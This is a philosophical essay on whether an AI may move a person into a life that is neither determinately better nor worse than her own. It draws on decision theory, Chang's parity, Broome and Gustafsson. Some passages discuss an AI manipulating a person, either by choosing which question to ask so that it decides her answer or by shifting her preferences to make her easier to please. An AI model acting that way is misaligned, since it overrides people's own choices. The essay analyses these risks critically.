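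Comparing scores across value functions requires adjusting their scales to match. In the example, every weighting gives 50 to a life at (50, 50) and 70 to a life at (70, 70), so a score of 46 means much the same on each. If one value function used numbers ten times as large as the others, the lowest score would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Decision theorists call this kind of rule "maximin". Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, retells an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either 100 dollars or a bullet, and option B brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, B looks sensible. Gardiner builds on John Rawls, who thought maximin suits situations where the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and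 could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

The choice between the ordinary improvement and the unprecedented life has the first feature, since there is no hidden fact to assign a probability to. It arguably has the second, because the unprecedented life scores at most 4.8 points higher than the improvement. It lacks the third, because a score of 46 is hardly a disaster for someone who now has 50. Rawls's conditions fit the more extreme cases that worried Alexander, where the ideal outcome on one view of the good is abominable on another.

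Outside such conditions, maximin can be far too cautious. A life at (100, 16) scores 49.6 on the least favourable weighting and 66.4 on the most favourable. Under maximin, a person would stay at 50, giving up a possible gain of 16.4 points to avoid a possible loss of 0.4. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he finds it attractive under certain conditions.

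A less extreme rule could give extra weight to the lowest score without ignoring the highest. Lara Buchak defends a version of worst-case reasoning with this feature in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), although she bases it on avoiding risk, not on indeterminacy. If an AI counts the lowest score twice as heavily as the highest, the unprecedented life gets 52, below the ordinary improvement's 58.9 but above the present life's 50. The improvement ranks above the unprecedented life whenever the lowest score gets more than about 27 percent of the weight, while the present life does so only when the lowest score gets more than about 78 percent. It is therefore much easier to justify choosing an ordinary improvement over a strange life than to justify keeping the present life when no improvement is available.

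Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, combines caution with trade-offs in another way. His rule keeps every option that is best on at least one admissible assessment, then applies the worst-case test to those that remain. He develops the rule mainly for sets of probabilities, but we can apply it to weightings too. The first step already eliminates the present life, because the ordinary improvement beats it on every weighting. The improvement is best at low weights on happiness and the unprecedented life is best at high ones, so both remain, and the worst-case test selects the improvement.

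But this rule can also lead the AI out of the clear region. Suppose there are three options: the unprecedented life at (100, 10), its opposite at (10, 100), and a balanced life at (54, 54). The balanced life always scores 54, but one of the two lopsided lives always scores at least 55, so the balanced life is never best and Stewart's first step removes it. That leaves the two lopsided lives, either of which might score as little as 46. Plain maximin would choose the balanced life, and so would the clear-region rule, because it removes the lopsided lives as outside the clear region before comparing the rest. Stewart describes a proposal by Paul Bartha and colleagues with a similar order, in which people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected value.

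### Does precaution forbid everything?

The clear-region rule resembles the precautionary principle in environmental policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the stronger forms of the principle give no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Banning a drug may prevent side effects but leave patients to die of the disease. He thinks people overlook this partly because of loss aversion, which makes them notice how a change might make things worse and pay less attention to the benefits they would miss by refusing it.

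Steel's version of the principle is meant to survive this objection. Anyone applying it must state how much evidence is enough, what kind of harm matters and which precaution to take. The precaution must be *consistent*, meaning that the same version of the principle would not also count against it, and *efficient*, meaning that it is the least burdensome of the consistent precautions.

Suppose that an AI must not choose a life if another available life would be better on some admissible weighting. If it can offer only the present life and the unprecedented one, this version of the rule forbids both, as Sunstein predicts. If it can also offer the ordinary improvement, the rule forbids all three, because the ordinary improvement, though clearly better than the present life, is worse than the unprecedented one when happiness gets a high weight.

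A defender could count only losses relative to the present life. The ordinary improvement involves no such loss, so it passes the consistency test, and it is preferable on efficiency grounds to leaving people as they are. But this gives the status quo a special role, which Sunstein attributes to loss aversion, so the defender would have to justify that role separately.

Another answer to him doesn't use the status quo as a benchmark. Steel mentions minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best one could have done is smallest. The table compares it with maximin.

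| Life | Lowest score | Largest shortfall, all three lives available | Largest shortfall, without the ordinary improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present life | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Ordinary improvement | 58.8 | 4.8 | not available |
| Unprecedented life | 46 | 12.8 | 4 |

When all three lives are available, maximin and minimax regret both select the ordinary improvement. Every option might fall short of another, but the improvement can fall short by much less than the other two. Sunstein's objection is therefore much weaker when there is a clearly acceptable option and the possible shortfalls differ this much. Without the improvement, maximin keeps people in the present life and minimax regret moves them out of it. People who want to be cautious then have to decide which kind of caution they mean, because "precaution" could describe either.

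Steel makes a related criticism of Gardiner, whose conditions for using maximin include having a precaution that sacrifices very little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. Under such favourable conditions, many rules that normally conflict lead to the same choice, so we learn little from the case about which rule to follow in harder ones. The ordinary improvement is a similarly favourable case, since even an AI that simply averaged the weightings would choose it, by 59 points to 55.

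Stewart shows that incomparable values don't excuse defenders of precaution from such problems, as some had hoped. He considers a rule that rejects an option whenever it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe. He proves, without assuming that all values are comparable, that anyone who accepts this rule can't permit such an increase in risk in even a single case, however good the other possible outcomes. Similarly, anyone who adopts the clear-region rule as an absolute ban must either accept that no possible benefit can justify leaving the region, or allow exceptions and find some way to say how large a benefit is enough.

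### A similar rule for creating minds

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose a rule of almost the same form for designing AI. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), they recommend that engineers avoid designing AI systems whose moral status is unclear, a rule they call the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle. As Schwitzgebel (2023) explains it, engineers should build machines that plainly lack any significant consciousness or moral status, or else "go all the way" to machines whose status reasonable people can agree on. Like the clear-region rule, the policy permits new things only if people can judge them.

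The case for creating only systems whose moral standing is clear rests on a dilemma that Schwitzgebel calls catastrophic in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*. If people treat doubtful systems as persons, they may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice. If they don't, they may commit terrible wrongs against persons. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel (2023) considers the policy most important when some well-informed experts place a system far below human moral standing and others think it deserves much the same consideration as a human being.

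Disagreement makes the dilemma worse. The Blog of the APA's *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe* (2023) presents a hypothetical case with two types of AI system and four defensible views: that both types deserve rights, that neither does, that only the first does, or that only the second does. Whichever view guides policy, people who hold another will think society is giving rights to things that don't deserve them or denying rights to beings that do. Unprecedented lives could divide people in the same way. If an AI offered one life with great happiness and little agency and another with the reverse, some people would see only the first as an improvement and others only the second.

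But the comparison supports the clear-region rule only up to a point. Schwitzgebel's dilemma depends on the possibility of error. A doubtful system may be a person, and people who treat it as a tool would then wrong it without knowing. If no fact ranks Alpha's two lives, an AI that moves her can't make that kind of error. Schwitzgebel and Garza raise a worry closer to Alpha's case, that moral intuitions and theories formed in a world without AI might fail when people meet very unfamiliar minds. Some questions about such minds could then have no answer, and others could be hard to answer.

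The two rules also deny different things to different people. When engineers decide not to build a doubtful system, no system exists to lose anything, although people may miss out on its usefulness. Alpha already exists, and the clear-region rule requires an AI to refuse her a life she may want very much, even if she understands everything there is to know about it. Schwitzgebel (2024), a later discussion of how to design doubtful systems, leaves more room for individual judgement once engineers have built one, favouring an approach that respects users by letting them apply their own moral judgement.

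## The case that only the person concerned may choose

The clear-region rule would keep Alpha out of a life she wants, while the no-loss argument would let an AI put her in it without asking. The middle position leaves the choice to her alone. An AI may describe the unprecedented life and move her into it if she chooses it, but it may not pick a weighting for her and act on it.

People already leave some large decisions to the person concerned. Suppose a student is torn between law and philosophy, and neither career would be better for her. Her friends can help her think, but they would overstep if they enrolled her in law school. They might have an excuse for interfering if one career would plainly make her miserable, but here they have none.

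Supporters of this position have to explain why Alpha's choice should count for more than the AI's. If no fact ranks the two lives, her decision to go has no better basis than the AI's would. They can point out that she has a claim to decide because she is the one who will live the life, but her decision might still be as arbitrary as a coin toss. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes a way for such a decision not to be arbitrary.

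### How choosing can create a reason

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang compares lemon sorbet with apple pie. The sorbet is tart and refreshing, the pie is sweet and comforting, and neither is better. They aren't equally good either. If they were, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it better than the sorbet, and it doesn't. Chang calls the two desserts "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She thinks the options in hard choices between careers, homes and partners are also on a par.

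Most reasons for choosing something come from facts about it or from what a person already wants. Chang calls these given reasons. When options are on a par, given reasons don't settle the choice, but the chooser can create a new reason by committing to some feature of one option. A student who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may have most reason to become a philosopher. Another student with the same options may commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither has made a mistake. People can also "drift" into whatever is easiest or will please their parents. Chang considers this rational, but it creates no new reason.

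If Alpha commits to the happiness that the simulation offers, her commitment gives her a new reason to go. An AI that moves her without asking has no such reason. Chang (2021) argues in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* that the AI also couldn't work out her commitment in advance by studying her, because people create their commitments when they choose.

Commitments can't do everything supporters of the middle position might want. In Chang's account, they can create reasons only within the limits set by given reasons, so nobody can will herself a reason to murder someone. The ordinary improvement is better than Alpha's present life on every weighting, so no commitment can give her most reason to refuse it. If she may refuse it anyway, as most people would think, her right to refuse must come from a more general right to run her own life.

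### Handing hard choices to people

Chang wants engineers to design AI systems around this idea. She argues that present systems assume that one of two options must be better or that the two must be equally good, and so force a ranking where there is none. In her chapter *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she compares an AI that decides for us to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career and spouse. The parents may pick well, but the child becomes the person they wanted her to be.

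*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang's team is testing the proposal on simplified models. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most. The team is also building a prototype app for personal decisions, which takes users through the values at stake and then prompts them to make a commitment. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that this is enough. He argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once can't identify hard choices, and that calling in a human won't work in many settings. The second point matters less for Alpha, whose decision leaves plenty of time for a conversation.

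A more basic obstacle to using the proposal here is that Chang distinguishes hard choices from indeterminate ones. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that when a vague concept makes it indeterminate what to do, a chooser may sharpen the concept arbitrarily, so nothing in the options themselves forbids a machine from tossing a coin. If there is no fact about how Alpha's two lives compare, Chang's view seems to let the AI choose between them by coin toss.

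A supporter of the middle position could reply that the two lives are on a par. Chang's account would then apply in full, but parity would be a fact about how the lives compare, so the original problem would disappear.

One can also accept the indeterminacy and deny that it makes tossing a coin acceptable. Chang's evidence that it does is a game in which Jack must sort a borderline bald man into one of two piles, which nobody would agonise over. Williams replies that Jack doesn't agonise because nothing is at stake, and returns to the Cabinet, the machine that makes a man's survival indeterminate. The man will get a holiday beforehand, and someone must do forced labour to pay for it. He can assign the work to the person who comes out or to a stranger, who would have to do much less of it. If he is the person who comes out, he should do the work for his own holiday. If he isn't, he should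 choose the stranger, who would suffer less. There is no fact about which he should choose, yet tossing a coin seems callous.

This is a good reason for an AI to take Alpha's future seriously. But it doesn't show that her commitment would create a reason when the comparison is indeterminate, and Williams describes such a choice quite differently.

### Judgements that bind later choices

On Williams's "mind-making" view, someone forced to act on an indeterminate question makes a real, if arbitrary, judgement about it, and that judgement binds their later choices. This supports the middle position without relying on Chang. If an AI made the judgement for Alpha, she would have to build the rest of her life around a weight she never chose, or else act inconsistently with the judgement that led her there.

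Chang is more permissive about changes of mind. She argues in *Hard Choices* that a woman who commits to building a life with George can undo that commitment a moment later if she can no longer stand behind it, although she may still owe him alimony. On this view, Alpha could lose her reason for staying in the simulation if she stopped standing behind her commitment to it. Williams would find her inconsistent if she reversed her judgement, but his requirement concerns whether her own choices are coherent and doesn't permit an AI to hold her to them.

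Binding also matters when an AI offers a large change in small steps. Williams models a person who looks at 99 colour patches running from red to orange and says whether each is red. Red could end at any of 100 places, and she is equally likely to settle on each. If someone shows her only the 91st patch, she has a 9 percent chance of calling it red. If she has already called the first 90 red, the chance is 90 percent, because her earlier answers have ruled out most of those places.

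In this model, an AI can't make Alpha more likely to end up far from where she began just by changing her life a little at a time. Late in the series she would almost always agree to the next step, but the chance that she gets as far as the 91st patch and calls it red is still only 9 percent, because she could have stopped at any earlier one. This no longer holds if the AI can influence her answers along the way.

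### Experiences that change what a person values

Alpha's choice is problematic even if the AI is completely neutral. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot assess in advance an experience that will change what they value, such as becoming a parent. Alpha can read a complete description of the simulation, but she can't know what its pleasures are like until she has them, and by then she may care about different things.

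This makes commitment harder. The student who commits to intellectual excitement has presumably felt some. Alpha has never felt anything like the happiness on offer, so she may be committing to little more than a description. She could commit to finding out what it is like, but that is a reason to try the life and may not be a reason to stay in it.

Paul's argument doesn't support letting the AI decide instead. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on her work and notes that AI assistants mostly can't access such experiences either. It also warns that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a person's future self and may block experiences through which she would grow. In the paper's simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences consistently made the population worse off. An AI that refused to move Alpha because her record shows that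 she loves company would also be making the choice for her.

### When the change produces its own approval

Suppose Alpha goes and is delighted. Her approval may not settle the matter, because the simulation may have produced it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. The usual model of an AI's task scores every outcome with a single fixed reward function. The paper's model has one reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

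In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. An AI that shows them to him scores −100 the first time, but this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later showing scores +100. If the AI judges each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, its total score is positive by the third step. Derek, by contrast, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

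Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. All of them either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. Five are closest to Alpha's problem:

| Whose preferences the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
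| Those she has at the start | The AI holds her to goals she has outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them |
| Every set she could come to have, all of which must favour acting | The AI may never be able to act |

The last row closely resembles the relaxed clear-region rule, which allows a change only if it is better on every weighting. For Bob, it permits only inaction.

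Most people side with the original Bob because conspiracy theories are false, but no similar fact favors the original Alpha. Suppose she gives happiness a weight of 0.42 before she enters and 0.55 afterwards. By her own weighting, the unprecedented life scores 47.8 beforehand, which is worse than her present 50, and 59.5 afterwards. Both weights are admissible, so neither version of Alpha is wrong about her well-being, and her later approval can't show that an AI was right to move her against her earlier wishes. The middle position therefore has to rest on what she chose before the change.

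That makes influence before the choice especially important. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far, and how fast, a system may shift someone's preferences compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. Such limits would catch large shifts, but even a small one can change what Alpha should do, since she should stay at a weight of 0.43 and go at 0.45.

### What researchers have measured

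Recent experiments suggest that such shifts happen even when nobody intends them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas between personal and social interests. Some first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed AI-generated text. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to recommend anything or advocate any values. Even so, the conversations moved participants' priorities towards personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more than the text did. Participants' ratings of the chatbot did not reliably predict how far their priorities moved.

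The effect had largely gone by the next task. Rahman and colleagues also could not separate the effect of conversation from that of spending almost four more minutes on the dilemma. Participants were advising strangers, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have changed decisions about their own lives. But the experiment is set up much like Chang's planned app, and a shift that fades within the hour could still determine what someone chooses immediately after the conversation.

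Longer contact can change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or another person. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 percent said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

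In a 28-day study of 981 people that the team ran with OpenAI, the share who would take personal problems to an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share who would take them to a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. These shares hardly changed among participants assigned to impersonal topics. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which included a three-week study, reports the effect described in its title. If AI makes human company less satisfying, it also makes the life Alpha would leave behind less attractive to her.

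This may not all be manipulation. People in the study by Shi and colleagues found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so some of them may have learned something. Alpha could similarly learn what the simulation feels like. But if no fact makes either life better than the other, a change in how much weight she gives happiness can't come from discovering the correct weight.

### When the question decides the answer

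A very capable AI could influence Alpha without changing her values. Suppose it can ask her either "Would you like never to be lonely again?" or "Would you like to leave everyone you know?" Both questions fairly describe the move. If the AI can predict that she will say yes to the first and no to the second, it decides the outcome by choosing which to ask, and asking for her advice gives her no real control.

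An AI that can predict a person's answers and choose which question to ask could steer the person's choice. Prediction alone wouldn't do this, since an old friend may know what you will order without ordering for you. Engineers could train the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but several honest questions might still lead to different answers. If the AI could also predict how people would label the examples, it could influence the standard of honesty itself.

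This is worse where no fact makes one option better. If one career would clearly suit a student better, careful questioning from different directions should tend to lead her to it. In Alpha's case, no such fact exists to make the answers converge. Chang could say that a woman who merely goes along with the wording has drifted rather than committed. But commitment is internal, so an AI that hears "yes" may be unable to tell whether she has committed or drifted.

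One safeguard would be to let someone else write the questions, or to pick among fair ones at random. The AI would then no longer control the answer, although it might depend on chance. A stricter safeguard would be to move Alpha only if she says yes to every fair version of the question. That would protect her from clever wording, but it would also exclude people whose views are closely balanced, as may be true of many who face an indeterminate choice.

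### People who cannot choose

Young children can't make this choice, and if nobody may make it for them, an AI must not give them unprecedented lives. It could still give one to a child whom illness would otherwise reduce to (30, 30), because the unprecedented life is better on every weighting, by at least 16 points. The middle position restricts choosing for others only where no fact ranks the options.

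Even so, the restriction seems too broad. Parents constantly choose between upbringings when no fact makes either one better, such as a childhood in the city or in the country. A supporter of the restriction could allow such choices as long as the child can later choose differently. That would permit a move to the country and forbid most moves into unprecedented lives. But waiting until the child can decide also influences the decision, because a child who grows up among ordinary people will probably come to value ordinary attachments and will choose as an adult with those values. *Constructive Alignment* notes that a suitable baseline for judging influence depends partly on a person's culture and stage of development.

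People not yet born raise a harder problem, because somebody else has to choose the life they begin with. Suppose Alpha settles in the simulation and wants to raise a child there. The child can't consent beforehand, and if she grows up happy with her life, that life will have shaped her approval from the start. If the middle position forbids anyone to make this choice for her, it amounts to the clear-region rule for new people, and adults who were free to enter unprecedented lives could not have children in them.

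## Whether "neither better nor worse" means that nothing is lost

If Alpha had nothing to lose either way, it would matter much less who chooses her life. The no-loss argument is meant to show that she has nothing to lose, but the step from "no fact makes her new life worse" to "her new life is not worse" is hard to justify. Its defenders could avoid this problem by holding that it is a fact that neither life is better than the other.

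Philosophers often call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, use the word broadly because philosophers disagree about such cases. Some think the options can't be compared at all, others that they are on a par in Chang's sense, and others that their ranking is indeterminate. On the first two views, it is simply true that Alpha's new life is not worse. But that doesn't mean she loses nothing, because "neither better nor worse" doesn't work like "equally good", whichever view is right.

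### A slightly worse life

A small change breaks a true tie, as the bonus on one of the donor's credit cards did. Suppose an AI offers Alpha a slightly poorer version of the unprecedented life, at (97, 7) instead of (100, 10). The poorer version is determinately worse than the original, by three points on every weighting. If the original tied with her present life, the poorer version would be worse than her present life too. But it scores between 43 and 61, while her present life scores 50, so it still scores higher on weightings above about 0.48.

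We also can't say that her present life is exactly as good as each version, because the two versions are not equally good.

The philosopher Joseph Raz made this pattern into a test, which Andersson and Herlitz quote. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and one of them could improve without becoming better than the other. The poorer version and the present life meet this test, because adding three points to each component of the poorer version still does not make it determinately better than the present life.

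The change can also be much larger than three points. A life at (77, 10) has 23 points less happiness than the unprecedented life and is worse than it by 9.2 to 13.8 points. Yet it scores between 36.8 and 50.2, so it is still not determinately worse than Alpha's present life. A company that wanted to save money on its simulations could cut those 23 points before she arrived, and the no-loss argument would give no grounds for objecting, even though the same cut a day after she arrived would plainly be a loss to her.

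A defender could add that an AI must never give someone a life when it could just as easily give her a determinately better one. This sensible rule would stop the company from making the cut merely to be mean. But the defender needs it only because "not worse than her present life" rules out so little.

### Two permitted steps to a plain loss

Suppose that an AI moves Alpha from (50, 50) to (100, 10), and later to (48, 48). The first move is not determinately worse for her, as we have seen. Neither is the second, because (48, 48) scores higher than the unprecedented life, (100, 10), on weightings below about 0.42. But after both moves, she is two points worse off than when she began, on every weighting.

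With the cheaper simulation, the loss is much bigger. An AI could move her from (50, 50) to (77, 10) and then to (37, 37). The first step is not determinately worse, because the middle life scores as much as 50.2 on one weighting, which is above her original 50. The second is not determinately worse either, because the middle life scores as little as 36.8 on another weighting, which is below her final 37. But after both steps she ends up 13 points lower on every weighting.

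The earlier AI moved someone out of the ordinary improvement and back to her old life because it revised the weight it gave to happiness. This AI can do the same without any view about that weight, by applying the no-loss argument to each step. This could not happen if the lives at each step were equally good, just as you still have ten pounds however many times you swap a ten-pound note for two fives and back.

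The obvious remedy is to have the AI remember its earlier choices. Williams holds that choices made under indeterminacy bind later ones, and argues that a sequence of choices is determinately impermissible if no single way of settling the question would make all of them acceptable. Moving Alpha into the unprecedented life makes sense only if the weight on happiness is at least about 0.44, and moving her on to (48, 48) only if it is at most about 0.42. No weight supports both moves, so on Williams's view an AI that has made the first is not permitted to make the second.

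This stops the chain if the same AI makes both moves. But if one company's AI moves Alpha into the simulation and another company's AI moves her out, each has made only one choice, so neither has contradicted itself. The memory of past moves therefore has to be kept with Alpha's case rather than with the AI. Before moving her, any system would have to find out which lives she has already had and who moved her between them.

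A simpler rule would forbid an AI to move anyone into a life that is determinately worse than one she had before. This also stops the chain, and it doesn't require the AI to take a side on how much happiness matters. But it allows a related problem, which Williams quotes from Chang. Suppose Alpha can have either the ordinary improvement or the unprecedented life, and the AI gives her the unprecedented life but later returns her to the life she started with. She is no worse off than at the beginning, but she has missed an improvement that was better on every weighting. Williams's stricter rule forbids this, because preferring the unprecedented life to the improvement requires a weight above about 0.55, and going back requires a weight below about 0.44. A defender of the simpler rule who cares only about losses might not mind that it allows Alpha to miss the improvement.

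Either kind of memory changes the argument, though. The no-loss argument compares the life a person has now with the life she would have next. Suppose Beth is also living the unprecedented life, but came to it from (40, 40). An AI is permitted to move her to (48, 48), which is better than where she began, but it is not permitted to move Alpha there, even though both have the same life now and would have the same life afterwards. If only one of these moves is permissible, then a move can need a justification even when the new life is not determinately worse than the one before it. This is reasonable, but it contradicts the no-loss argument's claim that such moves need no special justification.

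### When one person's move cancels another's loss

Memory does not help when all the changes happen at once. Moving Alpha into the unprecedented life changes her well-being by between −4 and +14 points. Suppose that running her simulation also harms her neighbour, whose life falls from (50, 50) to (37, 37), a loss of 13 points on every weighting. If we judge the outcome by everyone's total well-being, the change is between −17 and +1 points, so the outcome as a whole is not determinately worse.

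| Change | Lowest effect on the total | Highest effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha enters the unprecedented life | −4 | +14 |
| Her neighbour falls to (37, 37) | −13 | −13 |
| Both | −17 | +1 |
| Four people enter the unprecedented life | −16 | +56 |
| Four people enter and a fifth falls from (50, 50) to (0, 0) | −66 | +6 |

The last row is the most disturbing because a fifth person loses everything that makes her life worth having, yet the result is still not determinately worse than leaving all five alone. As an AI moves more people, their moves can cancel more harm to others.

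The same applies to benefits. If Alpha's move also benefited her neighbour by three points, the total effect would be between −1 and +17, so it would not be determinately good. Similarly, if an AI cured diseases while moving people into unprecedented lives, its overall effect might not be determinately good.

### Broome's greedy neutrality

John Broome noticed the same pattern in the value of adding people to the world. *Should We Value Population?* (2005) gives a short version of an argument from his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). It starts from an intuition he shares and calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person to the world seems to make it neither better nor worse, at least if her life would be neither terrible nor extremely good. For example, when a safer road saves someone's life, we count that as a benefit, but we don't usually count the lives of the children she goes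 on to have as a further benefit.

This can't mean that the world is exactly as good with her as without her. The intuition covers a range of lives, and a world where she has one of the better lives in that range is better than one where she has one of the worse. These two worlds can't both be exactly as good as the world without her, for the same reason that Alpha's present life can't be exactly as good as both versions of the simulation. Broome therefore considers whether the worlds with and without her could be incommensurable.

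*Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) illustrates what happens next with some very small worlds. The numbers stand for lifetime well-being.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose that adding someone at level 1 or level 3 is neutral. World B is world A with Cain added, so it is not worse than A. World C is better than B, since Cain gains two points, Eve loses only one, and everyone ends up equal. So C is not worse than A either, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B.

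But Eve is worse off in C than in A, which is bad, and Cain exists in C, which is supposed to be neutral. Something bad and something neutral should add up to something bad, yet C is not worse than A. Adding Cain has cancelled Eve's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up the good and bad things that come with it.

The argument becomes more alarming when applied to climate change. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome cites an estimate that, in a pessimistic scenario, climate change will be causing around seven million deaths a year by 2100. It will also change how many people are ever born, because people who die young have no descendants and huge numbers of people will have to migrate. If these changes in population were greedily neutral, climate change would probably not be bad overall, despite all those deaths. Broome thinks this is absurd,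 so he gives up the intuition and concludes that there is at most one level of well-being at which adding a person is neutral.

### How far the comparison goes

The arithmetic is the same in both cases. If the neutral level could be anywhere from 1 to 3, adding Cain at level 3 is worth between 0 and 2 points. Eve loses one point, so the whole change is worth between −1 and +1. Alpha's move also has a range of values rather than a single one, and the range is wide enough to cancel her neighbour's loss.

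It also doesn't matter whether we call the comparison incommensurable or indeterminate. Broome thinks there is no fact about exactly where the single neutral level lies. Rabinowicz points out, and Broome agrees, that this kind of indeterminacy can cancel harms just as easily as incommensurability can. Broome can accept this result because he no longer claims that adding people is neutral. A defender of the no-loss argument can't give the same answer, because that argument depends on treating Alpha's move as something that needn't worry us.

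Cain can't be worse off than he was, because he had no life before he was added, but Alpha already had a life, and her new one is worse on some admissible weightings. The change that cancels her neighbour's loss may therefore be a loss itself. This makes the no-loss argument harder to accept than neutrality about new people.

On the other hand, a defender can explain why Alpha's two lives can't be ranked better than they can explain incommensurability in the case of new people, where Broome complains that it looks like a fudge. The usual examples of incommensurability involve a conflict between different values, such as patriotism and love for one's mother, whereas a world with an extra person just seems to contain more of whatever value people have. Alpha's choice does involve such a conflict. To remove its indeterminacy the way Broome removes the neutral range, we would need to find the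 one correct weight for happiness, and the meaning of "well-being" doesn't determine one.

We also have less need to reject neutrality in Alpha's case. Climate change will alter the population whatever we think about the value of new people, so greedy neutrality threatens our judgement of nearly every climate policy. But an AI can leave Alpha where she is. We can accept that there is no fact about whether her move is good for her, as long as we don't use that to excuse what happens to her neighbour.

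### Neither good, bad nor neutral

Rabinowicz thinks that Broome gives up the intuition of neutrality too early, because "neutral" can mean two things. A change is neutral in the ordinary sense if, on its own, it makes the world neither better nor worse. It is *strongly* neutral if it also never affects how the world compares once other changes are added. A harm that makes the world worse must still make it worse when combined with a strongly neutral change. Adding Cain is neutral but not strongly neutral, so it can cancel Eve's loss. Rabinowicz therefore keeps the intuition and accepts that neutral changes can be greedy.

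This is a good defence of the intuition, but not of the no-loss argument. The argument's claim that Alpha's move needs no special justification assumes something like strong neutrality, which would let an AI safely leave the move out when working out the effects of its plans. But we have seen that the move affects whether the whole outcome is determinately worse, so it can't be strongly neutral. At most it is neutral in the ordinary sense, which doesn't entitle anyone to ignore it.

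Gustafsson, in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, would not call such a change neutral. He argues that things can be good, bad, neutral or "undistinguished", which means that they have value of some kind but are none of the other three. His reasoning also applies to Alpha's moves. Neither moving her to (100, 10) nor moving her to (97, 7) is determinately good or determinately bad for her, but the first move is better than the second. If the second move were neutral, the first would be good, because anything better than something neutral is good. Since the first move isn't good, the second can't be neutral.

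Gustafsson pictures value as having two dimensions, goodness and undistinguishedness. In our example, we can treat Alpha's move as having a goodness of 5, the midpoint between −4 and +14, and an undistinguishedness of 9, the distance from the midpoint to either end. A change is clearly good or clearly bad only when its goodness or badness is larger than its undistinguishedness. Her neighbour's loss of 13 has no undistinguishedness, so the two changes together have a goodness of −8 and an undistinguishedness of 9. Since 8 is less than 9, the combination is not clearly bad. This seems paradoxical only if we treat Alpha's move as a zero.

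The move is undistinguished here, but the life itself may not be. The unprecedented life is better than a life at (40, 40) on every weighting, so if a life at (40, 40) is good, the unprecedented life is good too. A child born into it would then have a good life, even if there is no fact about whether an ordinary life would have been better for her. Some stranger lives might be undistinguished in themselves. *Getting Personal* (Rabinowicz 2022) explores the related idea that a life can be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, although some such lives are better than others.

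Gustafsson accepts that, on his view, a large enough population of very short, mildly pleasant lives would be incomparable with a population of many very bad lives. He thinks this shouldn't seem strange (the published article said by mistake that it should, and he issued a correction), but many people will still find it strange. Similarly, an AI could ruin one person's life and, by also moving four other people, make the outcome incomparable with the original one. Gustafsson explains how this is possible, but his explanation doesn't make it acceptable to ruin anyone's life.

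### Counting each person's losses separately

The defender's best answer is to stop adding people's well-being together. Alpha's neighbour is 13 points worse off on every weighting, whatever happens to Alpha. An AI that checks each person separately will find this determinate loss and have to justify it. This answer suits the no-loss argument well, because that argument began with the thought that someone who complains of harm should be able to say who is worse off.

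The principle can't be an absolute ban on determinate losses, because almost every large project makes somebody worse off. A new hospital may spoil someone's view. The defender has to let benefits to some people justify losses to others, and then decide whether Alpha's possible gain of 14 points counts as such a benefit. It shouldn't, because the neighbour's loss would then again make no difference to the verdict. The natural rule is that only determinate benefits can justify determinate losses. This rule allows the hospital if it clearly helps its patients enough, but not the simulation if all it offers is an indeterminate change for Alpha.

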